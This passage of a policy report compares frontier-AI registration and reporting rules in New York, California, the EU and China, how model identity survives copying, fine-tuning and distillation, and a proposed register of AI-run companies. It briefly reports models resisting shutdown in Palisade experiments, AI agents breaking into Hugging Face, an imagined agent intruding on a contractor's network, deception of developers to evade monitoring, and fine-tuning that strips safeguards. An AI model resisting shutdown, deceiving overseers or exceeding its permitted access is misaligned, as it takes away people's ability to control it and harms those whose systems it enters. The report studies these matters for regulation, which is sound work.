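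This threshold also depended on OpenAI testing its own model and announcing the result. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if dangerous properties trigger regulation, developers will have a reason not to look for them. Suppose two companies train similar models, and one spends $5 million testing for cyberattack skills while the other does no tests. Only the first would find something it had to register.

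Capability therefore works better as a reason to add information to an entry than as the main test of who must register. A compute or spending test could require large developers to register before anyone knows what their models can do. If a developer then found a dangerous ability, it would have to update its entry promptly. Smaller developers would need to register only if their training data or test results indicated a specific hazard. They would still have an incentive not to test, but large developers would be registered whether they tested or not.

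## Registration and notification rules in the United States, the European Union and China

From January 2027, New York will require every large frontier developer to have a current entry in a state register. Most other rules on frontier models only require developers to send reports to officials or publish documents, but China tests many AI services before the public may use them. The official names don't make these differences clear. New York calls its register entry a "disclosure statement", and China calls its procedure a "filing" even though applicants can fail it.

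### New York's register of developers

The duty to register comes from New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in section 1428 of the state's General Business Law. According to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, the legislature passed a first version in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes, and signed the final version on 27 March 2026.

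New York bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model wholly or partly in the state unless they have a current statement on file with a new state office and have paid their share of its costs (New York State Senate, *Large frontier developer disclosure*, 2026).

Under the New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026), a frontier developer is one that has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or has started training one and intends to use that much compute. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up that first passes $500 million in 2027 therefore won't have to register until January 2028, even if it finishes a very large training run before then.

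The deadline may also depend on where the work takes place. Suppose a large company that has never built a frontier model plans a run of 3 × 10^26 operations. If its data centre is in New York, it should register before the run starts. If the data centre is in Texas and the company does none of the work in New York, it may not have to register until it offers the finished model to New Yorkers. Location matters less for companies that already sell frontier models in the state, because they will have to be registered wherever they train the next one.

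The statement must include:

- the developer's identity and every name under which it does business
- the address of its headquarters and of each office in New York
- for a privately held company, everyone who beneficially owns at least 5% of it, and everyone who did in the previous five years
- for a publicly traded company, anyone who beneficially owns at least 50%
- three contacts who can answer questions from governments

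A beneficial owner is the person who benefits from shares, even if they are registered in someone else's name. If a private developer's three largest investors own 30%, 12% and 4%, the developer must list the first two. If it later goes public, it no longer has to list any of them, even if the holdings stay the same.

Asking for beneficial owners addresses a weakness of the American aircraft register, in which thousands of aircraft belonged to trusts or likely shell companies. It is less useful for AI developers, because a company with $500 million in revenue can't easily hide. The contact details may be more valuable, since an official who hears of a dangerous model at night would know whom to call.

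Section 1428 doesn't require the statement to name any model or training run, so the two hospitals in the earlier example would have to look for the model's name in the developer's publications. The office could add model names to the form without a new law, because it can require more information than the statute lists.

A developer must renew its statement every two years, or earlier if the information changes materially or if ownership of the frontier model changes. The ownership rule is awkward because a developer that sold one of its models would have to renew a statement that might never have mentioned that model.

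Large developers also pay pro rata shares of the office's operating costs. Section 1428 sets no basis for the shares, which could depend on revenue or compute, or be equal for every company. If the office cost $5 million a year and ten developers split that equally, each would pay $500,000. The office would then have far more money to check each filing than the FAA had when it charged $5 to register an aircraft.

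A company that doesn't file or fails to correct false information faces a civil penalty of $1,000 a day, imposed after notice and a hearing. A company that doesn't file must also pay any assessments it owes. A full year without filing would cost $365,000 in penalties, which is less than 0.1% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, so the daily penalty alone is unlikely to deter a company of that size.

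The state may have a stronger remedy. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one when a large developer fails to publish or transmit a required document, according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*. A registration statement could count as such a document, but section 1428 has its own penalty, and National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* describes the two as distinct. The payments news site The Paypers reports that a state spokesperson declined to explain how the state would act against companies that fail to register.

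Section 1428 creates a registration duty rather than a licensing requirement, because it does not let the office reject a complete and truthful statement on the grounds that the developer's models are unsafe.

### Getting ready for 1 January

The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust (DIGIT), part of New York's Department of Financial Services, will run the register. It opened an online portal on 10 November 2026 and told large developers to register by 1 January 2027, the day the law takes effect. *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (Infobae, 2026) gives OpenAI and Anthropic as examples of developers that will have to register. Two days after the portal opened, the blog post *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) noted that the portal required a login and that neither the law nor the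 state's announcement named any company that had registered. The office must eventually publish a list.

New York is still hiring staff to run the scheme. In September 2026, Hochul appointed Marc Gilman as deputy director for the RAISE Act. He was DIGIT's first full-time hire, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*, although existing Department of Financial Services staff were already working on the law and more recruits were due to join. Attorney General Letitia James announced a separate AI enforcement unit on 17 November, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported.

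A handful of short statements won't need many staff. The harder work will come from the reports that the same law requires.

### What else New York developers must report

The state legislature's reason for these reports resembles Hadfield's case for a register. The New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) states in its findings that major developers already publish safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them provide consistent and sufficient information.

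Some of the resulting duties require disclosure. A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, protects unreleased weights and responds to incidents. It must review the framework at least once a year. Every frontier developer, large or not, must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. A system card can serve as this report if it contains the required information.

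Large developers also have notification duties. Every three months, unless it agrees on another schedule with DIGIT, a large developer must submit a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. National Law Review reports that the state's current guidance allows 30 days after the end of each quarter. Officials could learn from these summaries about a model that the developer never intends to release and need not mention in its registration statement.

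All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, or of learning facts that give them reason to believe it has. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The definition of an incident is fairly narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, meaning an event of a listed kind that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring counts even without injury or damage, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke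 it.

Under this definition, a developer might not have had to report an incident like the July break-in at Hugging Face. A break-in by AI agents into another company's systems would not by itself require a report. Officials would have to decide whether the agents had also deceived their developer, and whether the deception showed a greater risk of catastrophe.

The final law also dropped a rule on small models. The version that passed in 2025 would have treated a smaller model as a frontier model if its developer spent at least $5 million distilling it from an existing frontier model, according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*. Without that rule, a company that makes only small distilled models can stay outside the law.

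### California and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses the same compute and revenue thresholds as New York. The two laws require identical safety frameworks and transparency reports, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. A developer can therefore write one set of documents for both states.

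California has no equivalent of section 1428. Large developers send summaries of their internal risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and all frontier developers report critical safety incidents there. Once a developer concludes that an ordinary incident has occurred, it has 15 days to report it to California, compared with 72 hours for New York. California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation by a large developer. The law also protects whistleblowers, who might tell officials about a problem that the company left out of its reports.

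California's emergency office could compile its own list of large developers from the summaries they send, so New York's register adds less than it first appears to. New York also gets a list of owners, named contacts and dedicated funding. It can penalise a company for being absent from the register, without having to show that the company failed to report an incident or publish a document.

Illinois' SB 315 will take effect at the start of 2027. According to The Paypers, its requirements are similar to California's but add independent audits of safety compliance. An auditor can check whether a developer followed its published framework, which a registrar can't do from a list of names and addresses. If the audits are thorough, they would address Guha and colleagues' worry about unverified filings better than New York's register does.

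### The federal government's reporting duty and its repeal

For a little over a year, the United States had a national duty to report very large training runs. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president collect information from industry for national defence. The order directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, certain powerful models. They had to cover:

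- current and planned training, and how the company protected it
- who owned and held the weights, and how they protected them
- the results of safety tests in which people tried to make the model misbehave

Until the department set its own thresholds, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences. McKernon and colleagues later proposed a similar lower limit for a wider range of specialised models.

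The order also required anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a very large computing cluster to report its location and total capacity. The threshold was a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second in a single data centre with fast internal connections. That is about 100,000 H100 chips at the peak speed used in earlier examples. The developer in the previous section had 50,000, so at that speed it would not have had to report its cluster, but it would have had to report its training run.

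The order required notification but did not make it unlawful to train an unregistered model. Because it covered planned training, it applied to companies earlier than a rule tied to release would have.

In September 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent rule. Each quarter, companies would have had to report any training run above 10^26 operations that they were conducting or planned to start within six months, and any cluster above the threshold for clusters. The bureau never finalised the rule. President Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

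The duty therefore lasted less than fifteen months. A president can create a reporting duty by executive order much faster than Congress can pass a law, but the next president can end it just as quickly. By contrast, New York's legislature would have to vote to repeal section 1428.

The Trump administration has since preferred voluntary cooperation. Under the June 2026 executive order described earlier, developers may choose to share frontier models with federal evaluators. In late July, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* (Hess, 2026) reported that the framework's details were nearly final. It was still unclear how the reviews would work, what counted as a frontier model, and whether the framework would really be voluntary. A developer that takes part gives the government information, but it is not registering or meeting a legal duty to notify.

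The administration has also tried to limit state AI laws. An executive order that Trump signed on 11 December 2025 directs federal agencies to challenge those they consider an obstacle to a "minimally burdensome national standard". Hochul signed the first version of the RAISE Act about a week later (Axios, *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill*, 2025). An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so section 1428 will apply unless a court blocks it or Congress overrides it by law.

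New York's law lets the state office approve federal laws or guidance as an alternative standard for incident reporting, according to the law firm Davis Polk. A developer could then follow one set of incident rules instead of two. The option doesn't cover registration, so large developers would still have to file their statements in New York even if the federal government required its own incident reports.

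### Two procedures in the European Union

The EU's AI Act has one procedure for the most powerful general-purpose models and another for AI systems with sensitive uses. The two procedures are easy to confuse because both can lead to an entry on an official list.

Article 51 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning that their abilities or reach could cause serious harm across the EU. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Article 52 then requires the provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks. By either of the earlier estimates, a model the size of Llama 3.1 would require notification in the EU but would be too small to require its developer to register in New York.

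The provider can argue in its notification that the model, despite its size, does not pose a systemic risk, and the Commission decides whether the argument is convincing. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 operations as posing a systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It can consider factors such as the number of users, the quality of the training data and test results. This lets it cover capable small models that a fixed compute threshold would miss, provided it knows about them.

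Article 52 is a notification duty because a provider can release a model without the Commission's approval or an existing entry in a register. However, the Commission must keep a list of models with systemic risk, so the notifications help create something close to a register. Under Article 93, the Commission can later order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model if necessary, so a notification can lead to intervention, as registration would under Hadfield's proposal.

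Providers have had to notify the Commission since 2 August 2025, though those with models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the rules for general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. A fine of one hundredth of that, €6 million, would still be many times larger than a year of New York's daily penalties.

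The second procedure is registration in a database of high-risk systems, which Article 71 requires the Commission to maintain. Under Article 49, the provider of such a system must register itself and the system before selling it or putting it into use. The duty applies to uses listed in an annex to the Act, including hiring, credit scoring and deciding who can receive public benefits. Public authorities that use these systems must register too. Systems that help run critical infrastructure, such as electricity and water supplies, go into national registers.

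The provider enters its name and contact details, the system's name and purpose, a short description of the data it uses and how it works, the countries where it is available, and whether it is still on the market. The provider also uploads a declaration that the system meets the Act's requirements. For many systems, the provider assesses compliance itself, and registration does not involve an approval decision.

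Suppose a recruitment company uses another developer's frontier model to build a tool that ranks job applicants. The developer must notify the Commission about the model because of the compute used to train it, whether or not anyone uses the model for hiring. The recruitment company must register the tool because it is used for hiring, and would have to do so even if the tool were a simple statistical formula that took a second to train, provided it counted as AI under the Act.

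Companies were originally due to comply with the rules for these sensitive uses from 2 August 2026. An amending law, part of the Digital Omnibus package, took effect in July 2026 and postponed these rules to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as machinery, the new date is 2 August 2028. Since Article 49 applies to systems that the postponed rules classify as high-risk, providers will in practice have to register from December 2027. The amendment did not postpone notification for models with systemic risk.

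The EU already requires developers to notify it of the largest models, but its register for sensitive uses is still a year away. Neither procedure requires developers to record the training run itself.

### China's filings

China requires filings for AI services that reach the public and have what the rules call "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capability", which broadly means that they could influence what many people think or do. The requirement does not depend on training compute or the developer's revenue.

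The older procedure is algorithm filing, which began in March 2022 under rules on recommendation algorithms. It covers software that ranks, recommends or generates content, such as the code that picks the next video in an app. Within ten working days of launching a service, the provider must submit its name, the type of algorithm, what the service uses it for, and a self-assessment of the risks. If the documents are complete, the national or local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, has 30 working days to record the algorithm and issue a number. The provider must report changes and cancel the entry when it ends the service.

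On paper, China's filing requirement is a form of registration. The authority can return an incomplete application, but the rules don't list reasons for refusing a complete one. A provider that fails to file may receive a warning. If it refuses to correct the problem or the case is serious, it may be fined 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (roughly $1,400 to $14,000).

Generative AI services face a stricter procedure under interim measures that took effect in August 2023. Article 17 requires a security assessment and an algorithm filing. In practice, officials have developed a separate filing for generative AI that providers must complete before offering a chatbot or image generator to the public. The provider usually applies to the provincial office of the CAC, which reviews the documents and tests the service before the national office makes the final decision.

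The application covers the sources of the training data, the rules given to people who label it, a list of blocked keywords, a set of test questions and the provider's own safety assessment. A technical document from February 2024, which later became the basis of a national standard, explains what a service has to achieve. Some of its tests are:

| Test | Minimum sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
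| Questions that might produce unsafe content | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable answers |
| Questions the service should refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the service should answer | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

The second test requires a service to refuse at least 285 of the 300 forbidden questions, and the third allows it to refuse no more than 15 of the permitted ones, so a service that refused every question would fail the third test. This prevents developers from blocking every sensitive subject, including harmless questions about Chinese history and politics.

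China's filing procedure works much like a licence for a company that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public, although officials do not treat it as an administrative licence. Even if an applicant's paperwork is in order, officials can refuse the application because the service may give the wrong answers.

China's licensing standard has a list of unsafe content that starts with political material, such as calls to overthrow the state, and also includes discrimination and violations of other people's rights. A service could pass by avoiding these subjects even if its underlying model were very good at finding ways to break into computers. China's experience therefore shows that a government can test AI services before release, but it is weak evidence that testing would prevent the catastrophic risks that concern supporters of a frontier register.

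The measures also exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so a company could train a very large model for its own research without completing the generative AI filing. A similar rule would not have covered OpenAI's unreleased prototype.

The CAC has processed far more applications than a register of frontier developers would receive. By the end of 2024 it had counted 302 generative AI services that had completed the filing, 238 of them that year. By November 2025 the total had passed 600. These figures are not a count of China's frontier models, because they include many specialised services and different products from the same company. They also exclude applicants who failed or gave up, whose number would be a better measure of how strict the procedure is.

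Providers can use a shorter local procedure if they build an app on a model that has already completed the filing, and 105 apps or features had gone through it by the end of 2024. Since 2024, these apps have had to display the underlying model's name and filing number. The two hospitals could use this information to check whether their apps used the same model.

### The rules side by side

The following table leaves out Illinois, whose law largely resembles California's apart from the audits.

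| Rule and type | Object | Trigger | Timing | Content | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, section 1428: registration | Developer | Over 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Before developing, deploying or operating in the state, from 1 January 2027; renewal at least every two years | Names, addresses, owners, contacts | $1,000 a day, plus unpaid assessments |
| New York, other RAISE Act duties: disclosure and notification | Models, safety practices and incidents | Over 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million in revenue | Model report by release; risk summaries quarterly; incidents within 72 hours | Framework, model reports, risk summaries, incident reports | For large developers, up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
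| California, SB 53: disclosure and notification | Models, safety practices and incidents | Same as New York's other duties | Model report by release; incidents within 15 days | Much the same as New York's other duties | For large developers, up to $1 million per violation |
| US 2023 executive order: notification, revoked in January 2025 | Training runs, models and computing clusters | Over 10^26 operations, 10^23 for mainly biological data, or a very large cluster | Continuing; quarterly under the proposed rule | Training plans, security, test results, cluster location and capacity | Up to $10,000 or a year in prison for wilful refusal, under the Defense Production Act |
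| EU, Article 52: notification | General-purpose model | Over 10^25 operations | Within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that the model will | Evidence that the model meets the threshold; any argument that it poses no systemic risk | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU, Article 49: registration | AI system | A listed high-risk use, such as hiring | Before sale or use, in practice from 2 December 2027 | Provider, purpose, description, market status, declaration of compliance | For providers, up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher |
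| China, algorithm filing: registration | Algorithm in a public service | Possible influence on public opinion or behaviour | Within ten working days of launch | Type, use, self-assessment | Warning, then up to 100,000 yuan |
| China, generative AI filing: close to a licence | Generative AI service | Same as algorithm filing | Before public launch | Training data, blocked keywords, test questions, safety assessment | Warning or suspension of the service; fines under other laws |

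## When a copied or retrained model is still the same model

Several of these rules depend on whether a model is new. New York requires a report on each new or substantially modified frontier model, and the EU requires a notification for each model that crosses its compute threshold. A rebuilt ship can keep the number of its engine-room section because only one ship can contain that section. A model has no equivalent part, because altering a copy of the weights leaves the original unchanged and people can keep using both.

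### Three tests of sameness

Under the strictest test, two models are the same only if their weights are identical. Software can compare the files number by number, so the answer is always clear. But if someone changes one weight out of 400 billion, the test counts the result as a different model, even though no user would notice.

A looser test is shared descent. Two models share descent if one was built from the other's weights, or if both were built from a third model's. Officials need this test when they find a flaw in a model and want to warn everyone who has built on it. The test doesn't show how much the models differ. DeepSeek's R1 descends from V3, but a list of V3's abilities would leave out the long reasoning that made R1 worth releasing.

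Officials could instead compare behaviour, which is closest to what users care about but hardest to measure. If two models give equivalent answers to 9,900 of 10,000 test questions, the 100 differences could be trivial, or they could all concern weapons. Similar answers also don't prove that two models are related, because developers train unrelated models on much of the same text from the web.

Descent and behaviour are both matters of degree, so a register that uses them needs a cut-off, and small changes that each fall within the cut-off can add up. Suppose officials treat a new version as the same model if it used at most 20% more compute than the previous version. If version B used 20% more than A, and C used 20% more than B, officials would have to treat A and B as the same model, and B and C as the same model, although C used 44% more compute than A.

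### Seven kinds of copy and change

The table below applies the tests to seven cases. It assumes the original is a registered frontier model and somebody offers the new version to others. Lawmakers could reasonably exempt a company that adapts a model only for its own staff.

| Case | Identical weights? | Shared descent? | Similar behaviour? | New entry? | Who should make it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
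| Exact copy | Yes | Yes | Yes, if run in the same way | No | Nobody |
| Compressed copy | No | Yes | Usually close | A line under the original's entry | Whoever publishes the copy |
| Fine-tuned model | No | Yes | Anything from almost identical to very different | A line, or a full entry after a major change | Whoever fine-tunes it |
| Merger of two models | No | Yes, with two parents | A mixture that is hard to predict | Yes, naming both parents | Whoever merges them |
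| Distilled model | No | Not through its weights | Often similar on the tasks it learned | Yes, naming the parent | Whoever trains it |
| Service that changes weekly under one name | Not from week to week | Usually | Usually, but it can shift | One entry with a dated line per version | The developer |
| Agent that calls several models | It may have none of its own | No single line of descent | Depends on the models and tools | No model entry, but perhaps one for the agent | Whoever deploys it |

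An exact copy doesn't need its own entry, wherever it runs. Similarly, when a developer uploads a model to an online repository, the European Commission treats the developer, not the repository, as the model's provider. But two companies can run the same file with different instructions and tools, so an accident report should name both the model and the company running it.

A developer can compress a model by storing each weight less precisely. At half a byte per weight instead of two bytes, the 800-gigabyte file from the earlier example shrinks to 200 gigabytes. Almost every number in the file changes, though the aim is to keep the model's behaviour the same. A line under the original model's entry should be enough if it records how the publisher compressed the model and whether anyone repeated the safety tests afterwards.

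Fine-tuning is harder to classify because the amount of training is a poor guide to its effect. One company might teach a model its house style, while another removes the model's safeguards, as the BadLlama researchers did. Whether the new version needs a full entry should therefore depend partly on what it does.

The simplest way to merge two models is to average their weights. If a weight is 0.2 in one model and 0.6 in the other, it becomes 0.4 in the merged model. This usually works only when both models descend from the same base model. Merging takes almost no computation, so a compute threshold won't cover it. The original developers may not know that the merged model exists, and in that case only the person who made it can register it.

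A distilled model has its own training run and its own weights, so by the descent test it is unrelated to its parent, even if it learned most of its skills from the parent's answers. Whoever trains it should register it and name the parent. However, some developers' terms of use forbid customers from training rival models on their products' outputs, and a company that has broken such terms has a reason not to name the parent.

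If the two hospitals in the earlier example use the weekly service, and one reports bad advice in March and the other in April, both may give the same product name even though the developer has changed the weights four times in between. A dated list of versions would let officials identify which version each hospital was using. It would add 52 short lines a year to one entry, which is much less work than 52 full registrations.

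### The European one-third rule

EU law distinguishes sharply between changes a provider makes to its own model and changes others make. The European Commission observes that distillation, compression and merging make it difficult to say where one model ends. It therefore treats the large pre-training run as the start of a model's life, and anything the provider does to the model afterwards, before or after release, as part of that same life. The provider must keep the documentation up to date throughout and, for a model with systemic risk, must also keep assessing the risks.

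Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's summary of the guidelines, confirms that the provider's own fine-tuning never produces a new model. The weekly service would therefore remain one model indefinitely. The Commission lists distillation among the techniques a provider may use in developing a model, so a provider could argue that its own small distilled version is the same model as the large one.

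Another company that modifies the model becomes the provider of a new one only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats a modification that used more than a third of the original model's training compute as a sign of such a change. The new provider's duties cover only the modification, so it can add information about its changes and new training data to the existing documentation. If the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the new one does too, and the new provider must notify the Commission.

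A relative threshold treats large and small models alike. The formula for training compute gives 2.4 × 10^24 operations for training a model with 400 billion parameters on another trillion tokens, but only 4.8 × 10^22 for one with 8 billion. A threshold set at a fixed number of operations would cover modest changes to the large model but miss drastic changes to the small one. If the original developer trained each on 15 trillion tokens, the one-third rule would let a modifier train either one on up to 5 trillion more.

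The weak point is that the same change can have different legal results depending on who makes it. If a provider spent another 3 × 10^25 operations retraining a model that originally took 3.6 × 10^25, it would still have the same model, but an outside company that did the same work would have a new one. This distinction is defensible if the aim is to make someone responsible, because the original provider already is, but it is a poor way to track what models can do.

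It may also be unclear who changed a model, for example when a customer fine-tunes it through an API while the weights stay on the developer's servers. The Commission would decide such cases individually, and says that control over the weights may be an important factor.

The guidelines are not binding. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, although the Commission will base its enforcement on its own reading. The Commission expects those who modify a model to become providers only in exceptional circumstances.

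### When small changes add up

Suppose a base model took 3.6 × 10^25 operations to train. A third of that is 1.2 × 10^25. A company called Ash downloads the weights, trains the model further and publishes the result. A second company, Birch, then does the same to Ash's version.

| Step | Compute used | Share of the base model's compute | Over one third? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash's modification | 5 × 10^24 | 14% | No |
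| Birch's modification | 8 × 10^24 | 22% | No |
| Both together | 1.3 × 10^25 | 36% | Yes |

The Commission's test refers to the compute used for "the modification", which most naturally means one company's change. On that reading, neither Ash nor Birch becomes a provider, although a single company that did all the work would. Birch would be even further below the threshold if its "original model" were Ash's version instead of the base, because the threshold would rise to about 1.4 × 10^25 operations, a third of the 4.1 × 10^25 that Ash's version took in total.

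The Commission could still decide that Birch had changed the model significantly, since compute is only an indicator. But it would first have to notice Birch's model, and the rule would not require Birch to report it.

The result also depends on what the base model's developer has published. If modifiers don't know how much compute the base model took and can't estimate it, the Commission replaces the usual threshold, for a model with systemic risk, with a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24. Ash and Birch would then both exceed this threshold and have to notify the Commission. Because the developer hadn't disclosed enough information, they could do almost three quarters less training without becoming providers. If the developer had published the model's size and number of training tokens, Ash and Birch could calculate the compute from the formula and stay below the usual threshold.

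A running total would solve the problem of accumulation. Ash would state in its model card that it had used 5 × 10^24 operations. Birch would add its own 8 × 10^24 and register the result, because its work took the total past 1.2 × 10^25. The total would then restart from zero. One drawback is that a company making a tiny change might have to register because of other people's work. Lawmakers could avoid this by ignoring changes that use less than, say, 1% of the base model's compute.

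Even a running total would miss most changes that matter for safety, because removing safeguards takes so little training. The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet its one-third criterion and describes the criterion as primarily forward-looking. For now, thousands of small modifiers avoid paperwork under the rule, and officials have almost no record of the models those modifiers have made.

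### Later training in New York and California

New York's threshold is an absolute number of operations, and it includes later training. If a developer uses 8 × 10^25 operations on pre-training and another 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the developer has a frontier model. California counts the same way.

Outside modifiers will rarely exceed this threshold, because a frontier developer must have used, or intend to use, that much compute itself. A company that fine-tunes somebody else's frontier model with 10^24 operations hasn't. Suppose the base model took 1.2 × 10^26 operations and the modifier uses 5 × 10^25. The modifier would be a provider in the EU, because it used more than a third of the original compute, but not a frontier developer in New York.

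Both states use a test for a "substantially modified" version that sets no numerical threshold. IRMI, an American publisher on risk and insurance, notes that a large developer's published safety framework must explain how the company decides when a change is substantial enough. A developer could therefore count a dangerous new ability that took little compute, which is an advantage over the one-third rule. But two developers could make the same change and only one of them might report it.

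A developer that updates its model every week could reasonably conclude each time that the change was minor. After a year, the model might be very different from the one in its last report. The framework could prevent this by comparing each version with the last one the developer reported on, not the previous week's.

Neither state has a special rule for distilled models, now that New York has dropped its $5 million clause. If 10^26 operations cost $50 million, $5 million buys 10^25, so dropping the clause raised the threshold for distilled models tenfold.

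The deleted clause would have been hard to enforce, because officials would have needed to know which model's answers a developer had trained on. It would also have covered models that had learned only harmless skills from those answers. But it was the only part of the bill that covered abilities passed from one model to another without copying weights.

### Model families

McKernon and colleagues take the idea of grouping versions into families from the Food and Drug Administration, which accepts one registration for medicines with the same active ingredient that differ only in strength. The registry would hold a full description of the version that performs best on each capability officials can measure. For most other versions, the developer would report only a name.

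A model would need a full submission if it exceeded its family's previous maximum for compute, size or training data by 20%. It would also need one if it beat the family's best result on a test of a dangerous ability by 20%, or reached a set score, such as 80% on a test of whether it can copy itself and survive without human help. This last trigger would catch a dangerous fine-tune that used little compute, which the one-third rule misses. But McKernon and colleagues admit that reliable tests of this kind did not yet exist when they wrote.

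The 20% rule can also miss a large increase made in small steps. Suppose one developer had made both of the changes in the Ash and Birch example. The final version took 4.9 × 10^25 operations in total, 36% more than the base model, so it would need a full submission if compared with the base model. But the proposal, read literally, compares it with the previous best version, which is the first modification, at 4.1 × 10^25. The final version exceeds that by only 19.5%, so the developer could report just a name. Officials should instead compare each version with the last one that the developer described in full.

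A family would also expire two years after the developer first registers it. Any model the developer releases later would have to start a new family, to allow for progress in training methods. The proposal also suggests a full submission for versions released after three years, but the two-year limit would already require one.

Developers would have a reason to put every model they make into a single family, since that would mean fewer forms. To discourage this, McKernon and colleagues would make all versions in a family meet the same security requirements and have the same open-source status. If one version became subject to a new safety rule, the rule would apply to all. A developer that grouped one powerful model with 20 small ones would have to protect all 21 to the standard of the most powerful, so it would probably prefer to register the small ones separately.

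### How many agents are there?

A family groups models, but an agent can use models from several developers in one task. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes an imagined case set in 2030. A man lets his AI assistant improve his home internet connection. The assistant starts 17 copies of itself, consults another company's model, and sends small open-weight models to examine nearby routers. Three months later, FBI agents visit him because something in this group has used a defence contractor's network without permission. By then the small models have stopped running, and nobody can identify the program that approved the connection.

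The three scholars give six reasons why it is hard to say how many agents took part:

- A group of copies working together could count as one agent or as many.
- Models from different companies can cooperate so closely that they act as a unit.
- An agent can continue while its owner replaces its weights, instructions and memory one after another.
- Some agents exist for seconds and others for years.
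- A copy may include only the weights, or also the instructions and the conversation so far, and two copies can then develop differently.
- Nobody can reliably read an agent's goals from its weights, so an observer has to infer them from behaviour.

Arbel and colleagues separate two problems of identification. "Thin" identity links an agent's actions to a responsible human, which is the main aim of Hadfield's proposal for public identification of agents. "Thick" identity divides the agents themselves into units with consistent goals, so that the law can penalize the right one.

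They explain the need for thick identity with a story about identical twins, Anna and Betty. Whenever either twin misbehaves, Anna gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't change what Betty does. If both are happy as long as one of them gets what she wants, Anna may confess to Betty's crimes to keep Betty free. The law would have to treat the twins as two agents in the first case and as one in the second.

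A little evidence suggests that this matters for current AI systems. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments by Palisade Research, which tests AI for dangerous behaviour. When the researchers told models that the computer held their only copy and that they would never run again, models that already resisted shutdown did so more often. Arbel and colleagues take this as a sign that some models treat the survival of a copy as partly their own. But the instruction may have just made shutdown sound more serious, so the result doesn't show how many agents there are.

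Thick identity is more doubtful than thin identity because it assumes that penalising an AI system will usefully change its behaviour. Thin identity is often enough. For example, all the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July belonged to OpenAI, so a claimant would not have to count them to know whom to sue.

### Registering a company for the agents

Arbel and colleagues would register a legal entity that holds the agents' money and computing resources, instead of counting the agents. They call it an A-corp, short for algorithmic corporation, which humans would own and AI systems would run. It could own property, make contracts and be sued.

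The owners would have to disclose their identities, and a change of ownership would take effect only once a public register recorded it. Each A-corp would have a unique number and a secret digital key. The AI system in charge would use the key to sign the company's actions, and could give other systems limited permissions, such as to inspect network settings without changing them or to spend up to $100. A bank would check the signature and the permission, and wouldn't need to know whether it was dealing with the same agent as yesterday.

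For thin identity, the records would link a signed action to the A-corp and then to its owners. The argument about thick identity is more speculative. Agents need computing power and money for almost any goal, so Arbel and colleagues expect those in charge to share control only with agents whose goals match theirs. Badly run A-corps would waste their resources and fail. Those that survived would behave like single agents with consistent goals, and the law could influence them by threatening their assets.

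A badly run A-corp might do serious harm before it fails, and a rich owner could keep it going. The scholars support their prediction with economic reasoning and an online simulation of how language models respond to legal incentives. A record of real companies would be more informative than either.

Limited liability is another concern, because owners would normally risk only what they had put into the A-corp. If an A-corp had $20,000 and caused a $1 million loss, the victim might recover 2% of the loss. Arbel and colleagues reply that courts can already make owners pay when they have given a company too little capital or ordered the wrongdoing themselves. They would accept unlimited liability if experience showed a need for it.

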